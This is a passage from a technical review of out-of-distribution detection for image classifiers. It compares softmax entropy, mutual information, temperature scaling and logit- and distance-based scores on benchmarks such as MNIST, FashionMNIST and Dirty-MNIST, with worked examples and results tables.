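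Margaryan and Hamelryck attribute the spectral models' advantage over the convolutional model to greater caution on clothing. AUROC does not establish this, since lower entropy on digits would also raise it. The expected calibration error provides a partial check. It averages the difference between confidence and accuracy over groups of images with similar confidence, so a model's mean confidence on digits can't differ from its accuracy by more than this error. Mean confidence on digits is therefore between 90.3% and 93.5% for the spectral BCCB model, and between 92.4% and 100% for the convolutional model.

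The convolutional model was therefore probably the more confident model on digits. Lower entropy on digits would by itself improve its AUROC, so its much worse AUROC suggests that it was also more confident on clothing. This supports the explanation only indirectly. The mean entropies would settle the question, but the paper plots the distributions without tabulating their means.

Even if the spectral models were more cautious, the layer type may not be the reason. The spectral and ordinary BCCB layers perform the same operation with the same number of weights (8,624 in the whole model, excluding biases), yet their AUROCs differ by 0.08, and those of the spectral and ordinary circulant layers differ by 0.05. The spectral versions have their own prior and a more flexible approximation to the weight distribution, which allows weights to vary together. If the differences persist over more than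 three seeds, at least part of the spectral models' advantage must come from how the BNN represents and learns its weights.

Training time is another possible cause. All six models trained for 1,000 steps, but the loss of the spectral BCCB model levelled off earlier than the others, so we may be comparing a model that had nearly finished training with models that had not.

Convolution does not generally worsen results on this test. Abdelzad and colleagues' convolutional networks reached 0.979 in the same direction, while Kirsch's ensembles of fully connected networks stayed between 0.83 and 0.85. The low value of 0.621 came from a BNN with a single layer of small filters and a short training run. Isolating the effect of architecture would require giving the competing layers the same prior, the same approximation and enough steps for each to converge.

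### Optimiser and regularisation

Abdelzad and colleagues aimed to show that the optimiser affects OOD detection. Their results for each optimiser on MNIST and FashionMNIST use the largest softmax probability instead of entropy, but the two scores had similar averages.

| AUROC, largest softmax probability | MNIST→FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST→MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser with the lowest mean | 0.973 (Adam) | 0.605 (Adagrad) |
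| Optimiser with the highest mean | 0.980 (SGD) | 0.688 (Adam) |
| Range of the five Adam networks | 0.964 to 0.982 | 0.641 to 0.741 |

In both directions, the five networks trained with Adam differed from one another by more than the highest and lowest optimiser means did. Adam had the lowest mean in one direction and the highest in the other. With five networks per optimiser, there is no good reason to prefer one optimiser for this pair of datasets. Each optimiser also used its software's default learning rate, so a real difference between optimisers could come from the learning rate.

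The paper's more striking examples use another score and images of random noise. Abdelzad and colleagues looked for a cause but found no strong correlation with the networks' accuracy and no clear pattern in their internal features. They suggest, but did not test, that some optimisers may find solutions that generalise better.

Regularisation has a clearer mechanism. Once a network labels every training image correctly, it can still lower its loss by making its logits larger. If the correct class's logit is 5 higher than the other nine, which are all equal, the cross-entropy loss is 0.059. Raising the difference to 10 cuts the loss to 0.0004 and the entropy almost to zero. Weight decay penalises the large weights that produce such logits, and early stopping ends training before the weights grow further. Both methods can therefore keep entropy higher on both digits and clothing.

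We can't tell from these studies whether this also improves the ranking, because none of them varied regularisation alone. Abdelzad and colleagues used dropout and kept the weights with the lowest validation loss, while Raina and Schmah describe neither for their ordinary network. This and the larger training set could explain some of the difference between 0.979 and 0.793.

### Temperature: a wider gap from the same ranking

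Temperature scaling can change the gap much more than it changes the ranking. It divides every logit by a constant T after training, which leaves the predicted class unchanged. A T above 1 makes predictions less confident.

Suppose a network's top logit exceeds the other nine, which are all equal, by 10 for every digit image and by 5 for every clothing image.

| T | Entropy on digits (nats) | Entropy on clothing (nats) | Entropy gap | AUROC |
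|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 1.62 | 1.27 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.89 | 2.23 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.23 | 2.29 | 0.06 | 1 |

Doubling the temperature makes the gap almost four times as large without changing the network's weights. At higher temperatures the gap shrinks, because both groups approach the maximum entropy of 2.30 nats. Two models' entropy gaps are therefore hard to compare unless their logits have similar scales. AUROC stays the same at every temperature, because entropy in this example depends only on the lead, and dividing all leads by the same T keeps their order.

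Real logits have more varied patterns, so temperature can change the ranking. Take a sloppy digit whose two top logits tie, with the other eight 10 units lower, and a sneaker whose top logit leads nine equal ones by 5. At T = 1 the digit has the higher entropy, 0.70 against 0.34 nats. At T = 2 the sneaker does, 1.62 against 0.85. The higher temperature brings out the eight other classes, which were closer to the top for the sneaker than for the digit. For very large T,

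H ≈ ln K − Var(z) / (2T²)

where Var(z) is the variance of the image's K logits. Entropy then ranks images by how spread out their logits are.

Abdelzad and colleagues scored images by their largest softmax probability at T = 1,000. They called this ODIN, although they left out ODIN's step of adjusting the image. Mean AUROC rose from 0.978 to 0.989 on MNIST→FashionMNIST and from 0.665 to 0.746 on FashionMNIST→MNIST. The trained networks were the same, so temperature alone caused these gains. The second gain is large enough that it's worth recomputing AUROC after any change of temperature.

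### Losses that raise entropy

Some training methods raise entropy deliberately. The IsoMax loss, proposed by David Macêdo and colleagues, computes logits from distances. The network learns a typical point for each class, and the logit for class k is

z_k = −s · (distance from the image's features to the point for class k)

During training, s is a large constant such as 10. At test time it is 1, which is equivalent to raising the temperature tenfold. If a digit is one unit closer to its own class point than to the other nine, the correct class's logit leads by 10 in training, so the loss is close to zero. At test time the lead is 1 and the entropy is 2.23 nats, near the maximum. An image equally far from all ten points gets 2.30. The entropy gap in this example is only 0.07 nats, but it is enough to rank the two images correctly. A network trained this way normally gives high entropy even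 for familiar images.

A loss can also reward high entropy on altered images, as outlier exposure does on images from another source. Ren and colleagues trained a clothing classifier to give equal probabilities to all classes on clothing images with randomly changed pixels. They used NotMNIST to choose what fraction of pixels to change, then tested on MNIST. They compared this classifier with two others that used the same altered images differently, one of which was a two-class classifier. They scored every classifier except the two-class one by its largest probability over the clothing classes.

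| Training on FashionMNIST, testing on MNIST | AUROC ± standard error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0.734 ± 0.028 |
| Equal probabilities on altered images | 0.904 ± 0.023 |
| Altered images as an eleventh class | 0.877 ± 0.050 |
| Two-class network: clothing or altered clothing | 0.455 ± 0.105 |

This is fairly good evidence that the loss itself made the difference, since the baseline also used a LeNet-type classifier and each result averages ten runs. The reason is less obvious, because the network in the last row, which learned only to recognise altered clothing, did no better than chance at recognising digits. A network therefore does not simply classify digits as altered clothing. The extra images may have changed the features the classifier learned, but Ren and colleagues did not test this. The benefit also depends on the data, since the same loss lowered AUROC from 0.910 to 0.809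 when they trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN.

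## Ambiguous inputs also have high entropy

A digit classifier can give a badly written 4 a higher entropy than a sneaker, even when its predicted probabilities for the 4 are correct. If half of all readers would take the digit for a 4 and half for a 9, the correct prediction is 50% for each, which has an entropy of 0.69 nats. Better training doesn't remove this entropy, because the digit itself is ambiguous. A detector that flags high-entropy inputs as out-of-distribution will therefore also flag some ambiguous digits.

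### Two kinds of uncertainty

In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty by whether more data reduces it. Epistemic uncertainty is high for an input unlike anything in the training set, and falls once the model has trained on that input. Aleatoric uncertainty is high for ambiguous or noisy inputs, and does not fall with more data. For example, training on a thousand more 4s and 9s would not reveal which digit someone meant when they wrote a shape halfway between the two.

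They add that aleatoric uncertainty is meaningful only for in-distribution inputs. It describes how often each label occurs for a given input, and no digit label occurs for a sneaker. A network's entropy on a sneaker is still between 0 and 2.30 nats, but there is no true label frequency to compare it with.

Detecting OOD inputs calls for a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Predictive entropy rises with either kind.

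### Splitting predictive entropy in two

Since mutual information is predictive entropy minus the networks' average entropy, predictive entropy has two parts:

predictive entropy = mutual information + average entropy of the individual networks

The average entropy is the usual estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, and mutual information is the usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

Mutual information measures how far the networks' predictions are from their average. If network m gives class i the probability pₘᵢ, and p̄ᵢ is the average over M networks, then

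mutual information = (1/M) Σₘ Σᵢ pₘᵢ ln(pₘᵢ / p̄ᵢ)

Splitting the logarithm into ln pₘᵢ − ln p̄ᵢ gives the identity. The first term adds up to minus the average entropy, and the second adds up to the entropy of p̄. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. It is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are the same. Mutual information is therefore zero when all the networks predict the same distribution, whatever that distribution is.

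Suppose we give four networks an image of a digit halfway between a 4 and a 9, and then an image of a shoe. For the digit, every network assigns 50% probability to 4 and 50% to 9. For the shoe, two networks assign 100% to 4 and the other two assign 100% to 9.

| Input | Average prediction | Predictive entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit between 4 and 9 | 50% on 4, 50% on 9 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
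| Shoe, networks disagree | 50% on 4, 50% on 9 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Shoe, every network undecided | 10% on every digit | 2.30 | 2.30 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same average prediction, so no score computed from that average, including entropy and the largest probability, can separate them. The individual predictions are needed to see that the networks disagree about the shoe.

The last row shows a weakness of mutual information. In the entropy test, the ideal prediction for a shoe is completely flat, but if every network in the ensemble makes that prediction, mutual information is zero. Outlier exposure trains networks to make flat predictions on outliers, so mutual information could be a poor score for an ensemble trained that way.

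Mutual information measures how much the predictions of several networks differ, so it is zero on every input for a single ordinary network. That network's softmax entropy cannot be divided into a part due to ambiguity and a part due to differences between networks.

### Dirty-MNIST

MNIST is a poor test for this problem because it contains few ambiguous digits. In *On Pitfalls in OoD Detection*, Kirsch, Mukhoti and colleagues (2021) built Dirty-MNIST, a dataset with many ambiguous digits. They used it to argue that predictive entropy is the wrong score for OOD detection because it flags ambiguous ID images as OOD. The 2023 paper, by the same team, gives a fuller account.

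The team made the ambiguous digits with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and can turn such a list back into an image. They mixed the lists for two different MNIST digits and decoded the mixture into an image with features of both. They then drew several labels for each image at random, using the probabilities from an existing ensemble of MNIST classifiers, so an image halfway between a 4 and a 9 would appear with both labels.

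Some mixtures didn't look like any digit. The team removed these by discarding images according to the ensemble's mutual information, then selected images within each class to keep a wide range of entropies. The resulting dataset, Ambiguous-MNIST, has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images. Dirty-MNIST combines it in equal parts with ordinary MNIST, giving 120,000 training and 20,000 test images.

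They trained three new networks, a LeNet, a VGG-16 and a ResNet-18, on Dirty-MNIST and used FashionMNIST as the OOD set. VGG-16 is a much deeper convolutional network than LeNet. ResNet-18 has shortcut connections between layers, and they also limited how strongly its layers could amplify changes in the input.

| Network | AUROC of softmax entropy | Expected calibration error on Dirty-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
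| LeNet | 0.842 | 2.2% |
| VGG-16 | 0.840 | 2.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.830 | 2.3% |

All three networks were well calibrated, so their probabilities were about right across clean and ambiguous digits combined. They still separated the digits from clothing only moderately well, because the entropies of the clothing images overlapped heavily with those of the ambiguous digits, as histograms from Mukhoti and colleagues show.

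The softmax entropy of a ResNet-18 on test images stayed roughly the same as its training set grew from 1% to 2% to 10% of Dirty-MNIST, as expected for aleatoric uncertainty.

### How the share of ambiguous images sets the AUROC

AUROC averages over pairs of images, so its value on a mixed test set is a weighted average of two simpler values:

AUROC = (1 − a) · AUROC(clean digits) + a · AUROC(ambiguous digits)

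where a is the share of ID images that are ambiguous, and each term compares that kind of digit with clothing. For LeNet, a is 0.5 and the total is 0.842. Even if the network ranked every clean digit below every clothing image, its AUROC for ambiguous digits would be only 0.68.

Suppose a network has an AUROC of 0.98 for clean digits and 0.70 for ambiguous ones. Its overall result depends on the mix:

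| Share of ID images that are ambiguous | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.980 |
| 1% | 0.977 |
| 10% | 0.952 |
| 50% | 0.840 |
| 86% | 0.740 |

Clean MNIST hides this problem because almost no ID images are ambiguous, so a detector can fail on all the ambiguous ones and lose almost nothing in AUROC. Mukhoti and colleagues make the same point in terms of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. When one is known to be low, predictive entropy is a good measure of the other, and aleatoric uncertainty is low on clean digits. A high AUROC on MNIST→FashionMNIST therefore does not show that entropy measures unfamiliarity in particular.

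The last row of the table matches the Dirty-MNIST test set described in *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (2025), which has 10,000 clean and 60,000 ambiguous images instead of 10,000 of each. A result on that set is not comparable with the 0.84 above, even for the same network.

Half is also a much larger share of ambiguous digits than most digit classifiers would encounter, so the overall AUROC of 0.84 doesn't predict performance in ordinary use. The separate AUROCs for clean and ambiguous digits are more informative, because a reader can weight them by a realistic share of each.

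Testing in the FashionMNIST→MNIST direction exposes part of the problem without any artificial images, because many clothing images are ambiguous already.

### Entropy on the same shoe can vary between networks

Ambiguity explains high entropy on familiar images. Mukhoti and colleagues identify a second problem, which is that softmax entropy for a single OOD image can range from low to high among networks trained on the same data.

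In an earlier version of the paper, Mukhoti and colleagues illustrate this with five networks trained on a task whose input is a single number. The input range had two ambiguous zones, separated by a gap with no training data. All five networks had high entropy in the ambiguous zones, but in the gap some had high entropy and others had low entropy. The ensemble's predictive entropy was high in both the ambiguous zones and the gap, while its mutual information was high only in the gap.

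They also prove that some inconsistency is unavoidable when an ensemble's mutual information works well. Suppose an OOD image and an ambiguous ID image have predictive entropies that differ by at most ε, and the OOD image's mutual information is higher by more than δ, with δ larger than ε. The networks' average entropy equals predictive entropy minus mutual information, so it must be lower on the OOD image by more than δ − ε. At least one network's entropy must therefore also be lower on the OOD image by more than δ − ε.

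For example, suppose the ensemble gives these values:

| | Predictive entropy | Mutual information | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaker | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Ambiguous digit | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.70 |

At least one network must then give the sneaker an entropy 0.40 nats or more below the digit's. Used alone, that network would rank the sneaker as the more familiar image.

The proof applies only when the two predictive entropies are close. If the sneaker's entropy is much higher than the digit's, every network may rank the pair correctly, which is how single networks can reach an AUROC of 0.98 on clean digits. The three networks trained on Dirty-MNIST also had almost the same AUROC, so results over a whole dataset can be steady even when the entropy of a particular shoe varies between networks.

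### How well mutual information works

Mutual information stays low when all the networks in an ensemble make the same uncertain prediction for an ambiguous input, so the team recommends it over predictive entropy for ensembles. For single networks, they propose feature density, which estimates how common the network's internal features for an image were in training.

The clearest evidence for mutual information comes from active learning, which uses a score to decide which unlabelled images to label next. Mukhoti and colleagues started with 20 labelled MNIST digits, then added the five highest-scoring images and retrained in each round until they had 300 labelled images. On clean MNIST, an ensemble of three networks reached 90% accuracy with 155 labelled images using mutual information and 185 using predictive entropy.

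They then repeated the experiment with a pool of 1,000 clean digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. Mutual information again did better than predictive entropy, and the gap grew with the number of labelled images. A single network that chose images by softmax entropy peaked at about 50% accuracy. Most high-entropy images in this pool are ambiguous, so the network learns little from their labels.

However, active learning is a different task from OOD detection, and the way the team built Ambiguous-MNIST somewhat favours mutual information. They had removed images on which an ensemble disagreed strongly, so the remaining images are likely to have low mutual information under new ensembles too. Real ambiguous digits have not been filtered in this way.

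On ordinary OOD tests, the advantage mostly disappears:

| Training data → OOD data | Model | AUROC, predictive entropy | AUROC, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST→FashionMNIST, 500 digits | BNN | 0.831 | 0.816 |
| MNIST→FashionMNIST, 1,000 digits | BNN | 0.846 | 0.840 |
| MNIST→FashionMNIST, 5,000 digits | BNN | 0.942 | 0.938 |
| CIFAR-10→SVHN | ensemble of 5 | 0.977 | 0.972 |
| CIFAR-10→Tiny ImageNet | ensemble of 5 | 0.901 | 0.909 |
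| ImageNet→ImageNet-O | ensemble of 3 | 0.603 | 0.624 |
| CIFAR-10→SVHN | BNN | 0.911 | 0.790 |
| CIFAR-10→Textures | BNN | 0.969 | 0.564 |

The BNN results are from Raina and Schmah, and the ensemble results are from Mukhoti and colleagues. On MNIST→FashionMNIST, mutual information did slightly worse than predictive entropy at all three training sizes, as one would expect on clean digits, which have little ambiguity to remove. It did slightly better than predictive entropy on ImageNet, whose photographs are more ambiguous, though both scores were poor.

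Replacing predictive entropy with mutual information can make detection worse. In the last two rows, it lowered the AUROC of Raina and Schmah's CIFAR-10 model on textures from 0.969 to 0.564. The softmax entropy of an ordinary fine-tuned network reached 0.959 on the same images, so individual predictions could already separate them well. The most likely explanation is that, as in the case of the undecided networks, most of the sampled networks are unsure about a texture in the same way. Mutual information then subtracts the average entropy of their individual predictions, which is the signal that identifies the texture.

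Two papers report that mutual information detects OOD inputs better than the other measures of epistemic uncertainty they tested, but neither compares it with predictive entropy. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) found this on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and a dataset of food photographs, though a measure based on classification error was best for active learning. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) found the same on CIFAR-10 and also reports that the best measure depends on the task and the kind of shift.

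Mixing the two uncertainties can cause detection errors in driving scenes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Using Epistemic Uncertainty from Hierarchical GMMs* (2025) labels each point of a laser scan of a street. In one scene, an ensemble's predictive entropy was high along the border between a sidewalk and the vegetation beside it, where the correct label is unclear. The detector flagged the border as OOD and missed a placard that was OOD. The paper's own measure of epistemic uncertainty, which is not mutual information, matched the OOD objects more closely.

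Dirty-MNIST has become a common test for BNNs. *Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs* (2025) plots mutual information against softmax entropy for each image. In the ideal result, ambiguous digits have high softmax entropy and almost no mutual information, and clothing has the reverse. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) uses the two groups in the same way. This ideal is sensible for ambiguous digits but too strict for clothing. A BNN whose weight samples each give a high-entropy prediction for a shoe would fall short of it, even though such predictions are no defect when the aim is to detect that the shoe is out-of-distribution.

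### Does disagreement vanish with more data?

Mutual information has another possible weakness. As a Bayesian model gets more training data, its distribution over the weights narrows, so predictions from different weight samples differ less. Li and colleagues argue that with unlimited ID data, this distribution would shrink to a point and epistemic uncertainty would be zero everywhere, yet OOD inputs would still exist. They conclude that epistemic uncertainty and being out-of-distribution are different things.

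To illustrate this, they took features from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and fitted a Bayesian last layer to tell airplanes, dogs and trucks apart. With more training data, the distribution over that layer's weights narrowed and out-of-distribution detection got worse, approaching the performance of a model without a weight distribution.

The argument is strongest for a model like this one, with fixed features and one linear layer, because enough data can determine all of its weights. It is weaker for a whole network, because deep networks that make the same predictions on every digit can still make different predictions on a shoe. Experiments are needed to determine whether a trained ensemble or BNN retains those differences.

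Experiments have given mixed results on whether mutual information detects OOD inputs better with more training data. In Raina and Schmah's results, its AUROC rose from 0.816 to 0.938 as the training set grew from 500 digits to 5,000. Disagreement can shrink on clothing without harming detection if it shrinks faster on digits. With CIFAR-10 and SVHN, however, Fellaji and Pennerath found that small networks trained on many images disagreed less about the OOD images than about the ID ones. One should therefore check mutual information again after enlarging the training set.

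### Uncertain about the label or about the source

Li and colleagues object to mixing aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, but they also argue that even a perfect measure of either would not show whether an input is OOD. Both concern which known label is correct, not where the input came from. An ID image may have several plausible labels, and an OOD image may closely match one.

They tested the first possibility on ImageNet, whose photographs often show objects from more than one class. A picture of a desk, for example, might reasonably be labelled "keyboard" or "mouse". They used human annotations to find images with several valid labels, then scored these images with five pretrained networks. Average uncertainty was much higher on them than on other ImageNet images. They then compared the ambiguous images with ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from classes outside the thousand used in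 training. Scores based on the logits separated the two sets with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

This is stronger evidence than Dirty-MNIST in one respect, because the ambiguity occurs naturally in a standard benchmark. A deployed classifier would receive similar images.

For the second possibility, they measured FPR95 with ID as the positive group, which is the share of OOD images accepted as familiar. They tested 14 networks on three OOD sets, and this share averaged above 60% for each of four scores, including entropy and the largest softmax probability. With entropy, it ranged from 45% to 86% on ImageNet-OOD and from 31% to 61% on textures. The largest network, pretrained on a huge collection of images, had the 45% rate on ImageNet-OOD.

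Some of these misses come from confident predictions on OOD images. A ResNet-50 often made very confident predictions on photographs of striped patterns, and none of the scores detected them much better than chance. Other misses may result from ambiguous ID images, which raise the threshold. Suppose the prediction for one digit in ten is split evenly between two classes, giving an entropy of 0.69 nats. A threshold that accepts 95% of digits must then be at least 0.69. A sneaker with a 90% predicted probability of being a "7" and the rest spread evenly has an entropy of 0.54 and is accepted, although it would stand out clearly from well-written digits.

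Li and colleagues' evidence from language is less convincing. They trained on one collection of sentence pairs and treated another, SNLI, as OOD. Entropy-based detection classified 96% of the SNLI pairs as in-distribution. However, SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so a network could be both confident and correct about these pairs. SNLI is therefore a covariate shift, and one would usually want the network to make a prediction on it.

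### When flagging ambiguous inputs is useful

This criticism is much weaker if the aim is to refuse inputs that the model may get wrong. A digit classifier should send an image that is equally likely to be a 4 or a 9 to a person, since its own guess would be wrong about half the time. That person may not care whether the system withheld the image because it was ambiguous or because it was unfamiliar. By this standard, a sneaker with lower entropy than an ambiguous digit is a problem only if the system accepts the sneaker.

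Simple confidence scores do well at predicting a classifier's errors. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, still treat the largest softmax probability as the standard baseline for this task. OOD detection methods that measure distances between features consistently do worse at it. Li and colleagues also concede that the largest softmax probability tends to match the best methods on OOD benchmarks, including the harder ones.

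Some wrong predictions still have high confidence. Shin and Kim note that a small change in an image's features affects the largest probability only if it has a component along one direction. In a vision transformer with 768 features, the other 767 directions have no effect to a first approximation. They therefore combined the largest probability with a measure of how typical an image's features are for its predicted class. They tested five networks on changed test data, and the combined score ranked errors at least as well as the largest probability alone in 382 of 385 pairings of network and data. The gains were small where the largest probability already ranked errors well.

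The distinction also matters when ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs need different treatment. A person can resolve an ambiguous image by choosing between two digits, but a stream of shoe images means that something is wrong with the camera or the sorting. A count of high-entropy images meant to detect such a fault would also include every badly written digit. Mislabelled training data make this worse. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) found that networks trained on noisy labels make many low-confidence errors on familiar images, and that the scores of these errors overlap with those of OOD images.

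Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, propose two scores with separate thresholds, one for whether the input is familiar and one for whether the label is likely to be correct. The system answers only if both scores pass their thresholds. They count accepting an OOD image and accepting a wrong label as the same kind of failure, which matches the aim of refusing bad answers.

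Their joint measure can change which model looks better. They trained two networks on CIFAR-100, one normally and one with CutMix, which pastes pieces of training images into one another. The CutMix network was better at detecting MNIST digits as OOD, but the ordinary network ranked its own errors better and scored higher on the joint measure.

Two scores can't do worse than one in this comparison, because it uses the pair of thresholds that works best on the test data, and one threshold can always be set to accept everything. A deployed system would have to fix both thresholds in advance and might gain less. Li, Sha and colleagues found that, even with the best thresholds, adding an OOD score to the largest softmax probability helped clearly with far OOD images but only marginally with near OOD ones.

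## Other scores from the same classifier

When entropy separates familiar and unfamiliar images poorly, the network may have lost the information that distinguishes them, or the score may not use it. Computing other scores from the same trained network can show which. Raina and Schmah did this with their ordinary network trained on 500 digits. When the unfamiliar images were handwritten characters from Omniglot, softmax entropy had an AUROC of 0.145, which means that the characters usually had lower entropy than the digits. A score based on distances between logits had an AUROC of 0.991 for the same network, so the logits did contain the information needed to separate the two sets.

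A classifier turns pixels into features, then logits, then probabilities, and each step can discard differences between inputs. Scores computed from the features or logits can therefore reflect differences that are missing from the probabilities, though they aren't always better at detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

### Scores computed from logits

Three common alternatives to entropy need only the logits z₁, …, z_K:

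- maximum softmax probability = maxᵢ pᵢ
- maximum logit = maxᵢ zᵢ
- energy = −T ln Σᵢ exp(zᵢ / T), usually with T = 1

A low maximum probability, a low maximum logit or a high energy suggests an OOD input. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the maximum probability as their baseline. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) proposed the maximum logit in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, where it outperformed earlier detectors on photographs with several labels each and on images labelled pixel by pixel. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed the energy score in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*.

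Three predictions over three classes show how the scores differ. The last column reverses the sign of energy so that higher means more familiar.

| Logits | Entropy (nats) | Maximum probability | Maximum logit | Negative energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, 0 | 0.001 | 99.99% | 10 | 10.00 |
| 110, 100, 100 | 0.001 | 99.99% | 110 | 110.00 |
| 10, 10, 0 | 0.69 | 50% | 10 | 10.69 |

The first two rows have the same probabilities because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding 100 to every logit multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division. If familiar images tend to have larger logits overall, the maximum logit and energy can reflect this, but entropy can't.

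The third row could be a digit halfway between a 4 and a 9. Its entropy is high, but its maximum logit equals that of the clear digit in the first row, and its negative energy is slightly higher. Maximum logit and negative energy can therefore avoid flagging an ambiguous digit if the network assigns large logits to both plausible classes. If those logits are only 5 each, both scores flag the digit too.

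With T = 1, Liu and colleagues' derivation gives a simple relation between the scores:

negative energy = maximum logit − ln(maximum probability)

The last term adds between 0 and ln K, so with ten classes, negative energy and the maximum logit differ by at most 2.30. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) found that the best of the three scores depends on the architecture. The maximum probability did best with ResNet-50d, energy with MobileNetV3, and the maximum logit with Swin Transformer.

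In an example from Liu and colleagues, a network trained on CIFAR-10 assigned its top class a probability of 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 for an image of a house number. The negative energies were further apart, at 11.19 and 7.11. Across six OOD datasets, replacing the maximum probability with energy cut the share of OOD images accepted at the usual 95% threshold from 51% to 33%. Mean AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and AUROC on the textures dataset fell from 0.885 to 0.852.

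"Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" argues that energy works because training lowers it on familiar inputs, but the argument has a gap. Cross-entropy depends only on the predicted probabilities, so adding the same number to all of an image's logits changes its energy but not its loss. Minimizing the loss therefore does not ensure that digits have lower energy than clothing.

### Scores computed from distances and densities

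Other scores compare an image's features with those of the training images. Let h be the list of features from the layer before the logits.

**Nearest-neighbour distance** is the distance from h to the k-th closest training image:

d(x) = ‖h − h₍ₖ₎‖

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) scales every feature vector to length 1. The method doesn't assume that the features follow a particular distribution, but it has to store the features of every training image. For 60,000 images with 2,048 features each, that takes about 490 megabytes at 32 bits per feature.

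**Mahalanobis distance** measures how far h is from the nearest class mean, relative to how much features normally vary in each direction:

M(x) = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the mean feature list of class c and Σ is a covariance matrix shared by all classes. A deviation of 3 increases the distance much more in a direction where the standard deviation is 0.1 than in one where it is 5. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) introduced this score for neural networks. The full method also slightly alters each test image and combines distances from several layers, which adds settings to tune. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) found that a version without class labels worked almost as well, which suggests the score does not depend on how confident the classifier is.

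**Class-wise Gaussian feature density** gives each class its own covariance matrix Σ_c and adds up the densities:

q(h) = Σ_c π_c · N(h; μ_c, Σ_c)

where π_c is the share of training images in class c and N is the Gaussian density. A low q(h) suggests an OOD input. Separate matrices can fit the classes better but require more data. Raina and Schmah's smallest training set had only 40 images per digit. The last hidden layer of a standard LeNet-5 has 84 features, and a covariance matrix estimated from 40 images can't be inverted for 84 features. A shared matrix could use all 400 images.

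### Comparing scores on the same network

Raina and Schmah applied the maximum logit and two nearest-neighbour scores to each of their trained networks. They measured distances between logits instead of features, using the fifth-nearest neighbour for MNIST. Their class-conditioned version is

d(x) + (distance to the closest class) − (average distance to the other classes)

where the distance to a class means the distance to the fifth-nearest training image of that class. The score is high for images far from all training images, and for images about equally far from every class. Like entropy, it can therefore flag ambiguous digits.

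The BNN's scores are computed from logits averaged over the weight samples. The table shows results for MNIST→FashionMNIST with the set of 5,000 digits. "Flagged" is the share of digits flagged at the threshold that flags 95% of clothing images.

| Score | AUROC, ordinary | Flagged, ordinary | AUROC, BNN | Flagged, BNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.793 | 71% | 0.942 | 21% |
| Maximum logit | 0.834 | 54% | 0.982 | 8% |
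| Nearest neighbour | 0.892 | 33% | 0.916 | 26% |
| Class-conditioned nearest neighbour | 0.953 | 16% | 0.979 | 8% |

The ordinary network with the class-conditioned score did slightly better than the BNN with entropy. Much of the ordinary network's poor result therefore came from using entropy as the score. The BNN still did better than the ordinary network in every row, so changing the model also helped.

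Averaging logits may explain why the maximum logit works so well for the BNN. Suppose half of the weight samples give a sneaker a logit of 10 for "7" and the other half give it 10 for "2", with zeros elsewhere. The averaged logits are 5 and 5, so the maximum drops from 10 to 5, while a digit that gets 10 for the same class from every sample keeps a maximum of 10. The table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from averaging logits instead of probabilities, because Raina and Schmah do not report the entropy computed from the averaged logits.

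The ranking of the scores changes with the data. For the ordinary network trained on 1,000 digits, the maximum logit did worse than entropy on clothing (0.610 against 0.680). With 5,000 digits, it did better than entropy on clothing but worse on the other three OOD sets, including Omniglot (0.592 against 0.717). For an ordinary network fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, plain nearest-neighbour distance averaged 0.818 over four OOD sets, compared with 0.905 for entropy. Someone who chose a score from the clothing results alone could easily choose the wrong one for another kind of input.

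### Mahalanobis distance and DUQ on FashionMNIST→MNIST

Two older studies reported large gains from using distance-based scores in the harder direction of the test. Ren and colleagues compared scores on the same kind of classifier, while van Amersfoort and colleagues compared an ordinary softmax network with their own model, DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification).

| Study | Method | AUROC |
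|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Maximum probability | 0.734 |
| Ren and colleagues | Entropy | 0.746 |
| Ren and colleagues | Mahalanobis distance | 0.942 |
| van Amersfoort and colleagues | Softmax network | 0.843 |
| van Amersfoort and colleagues | DUQ without gradient penalty | 0.948 |
| van Amersfoort and colleagues | DUQ | 0.955 |

The studies used different architectures, so the difference between 0.942 and 0.955 is weak evidence about how the two methods compare. The gains within each study are more informative.

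DUQ replaces the softmax layer with distances. Each class has a typical point e_c, called a centroid, and a matrix W_c that maps the features into the centroid's space. The score for class c is

K_c = exp(−‖W_c h − e_c‖² / (2nσ²))

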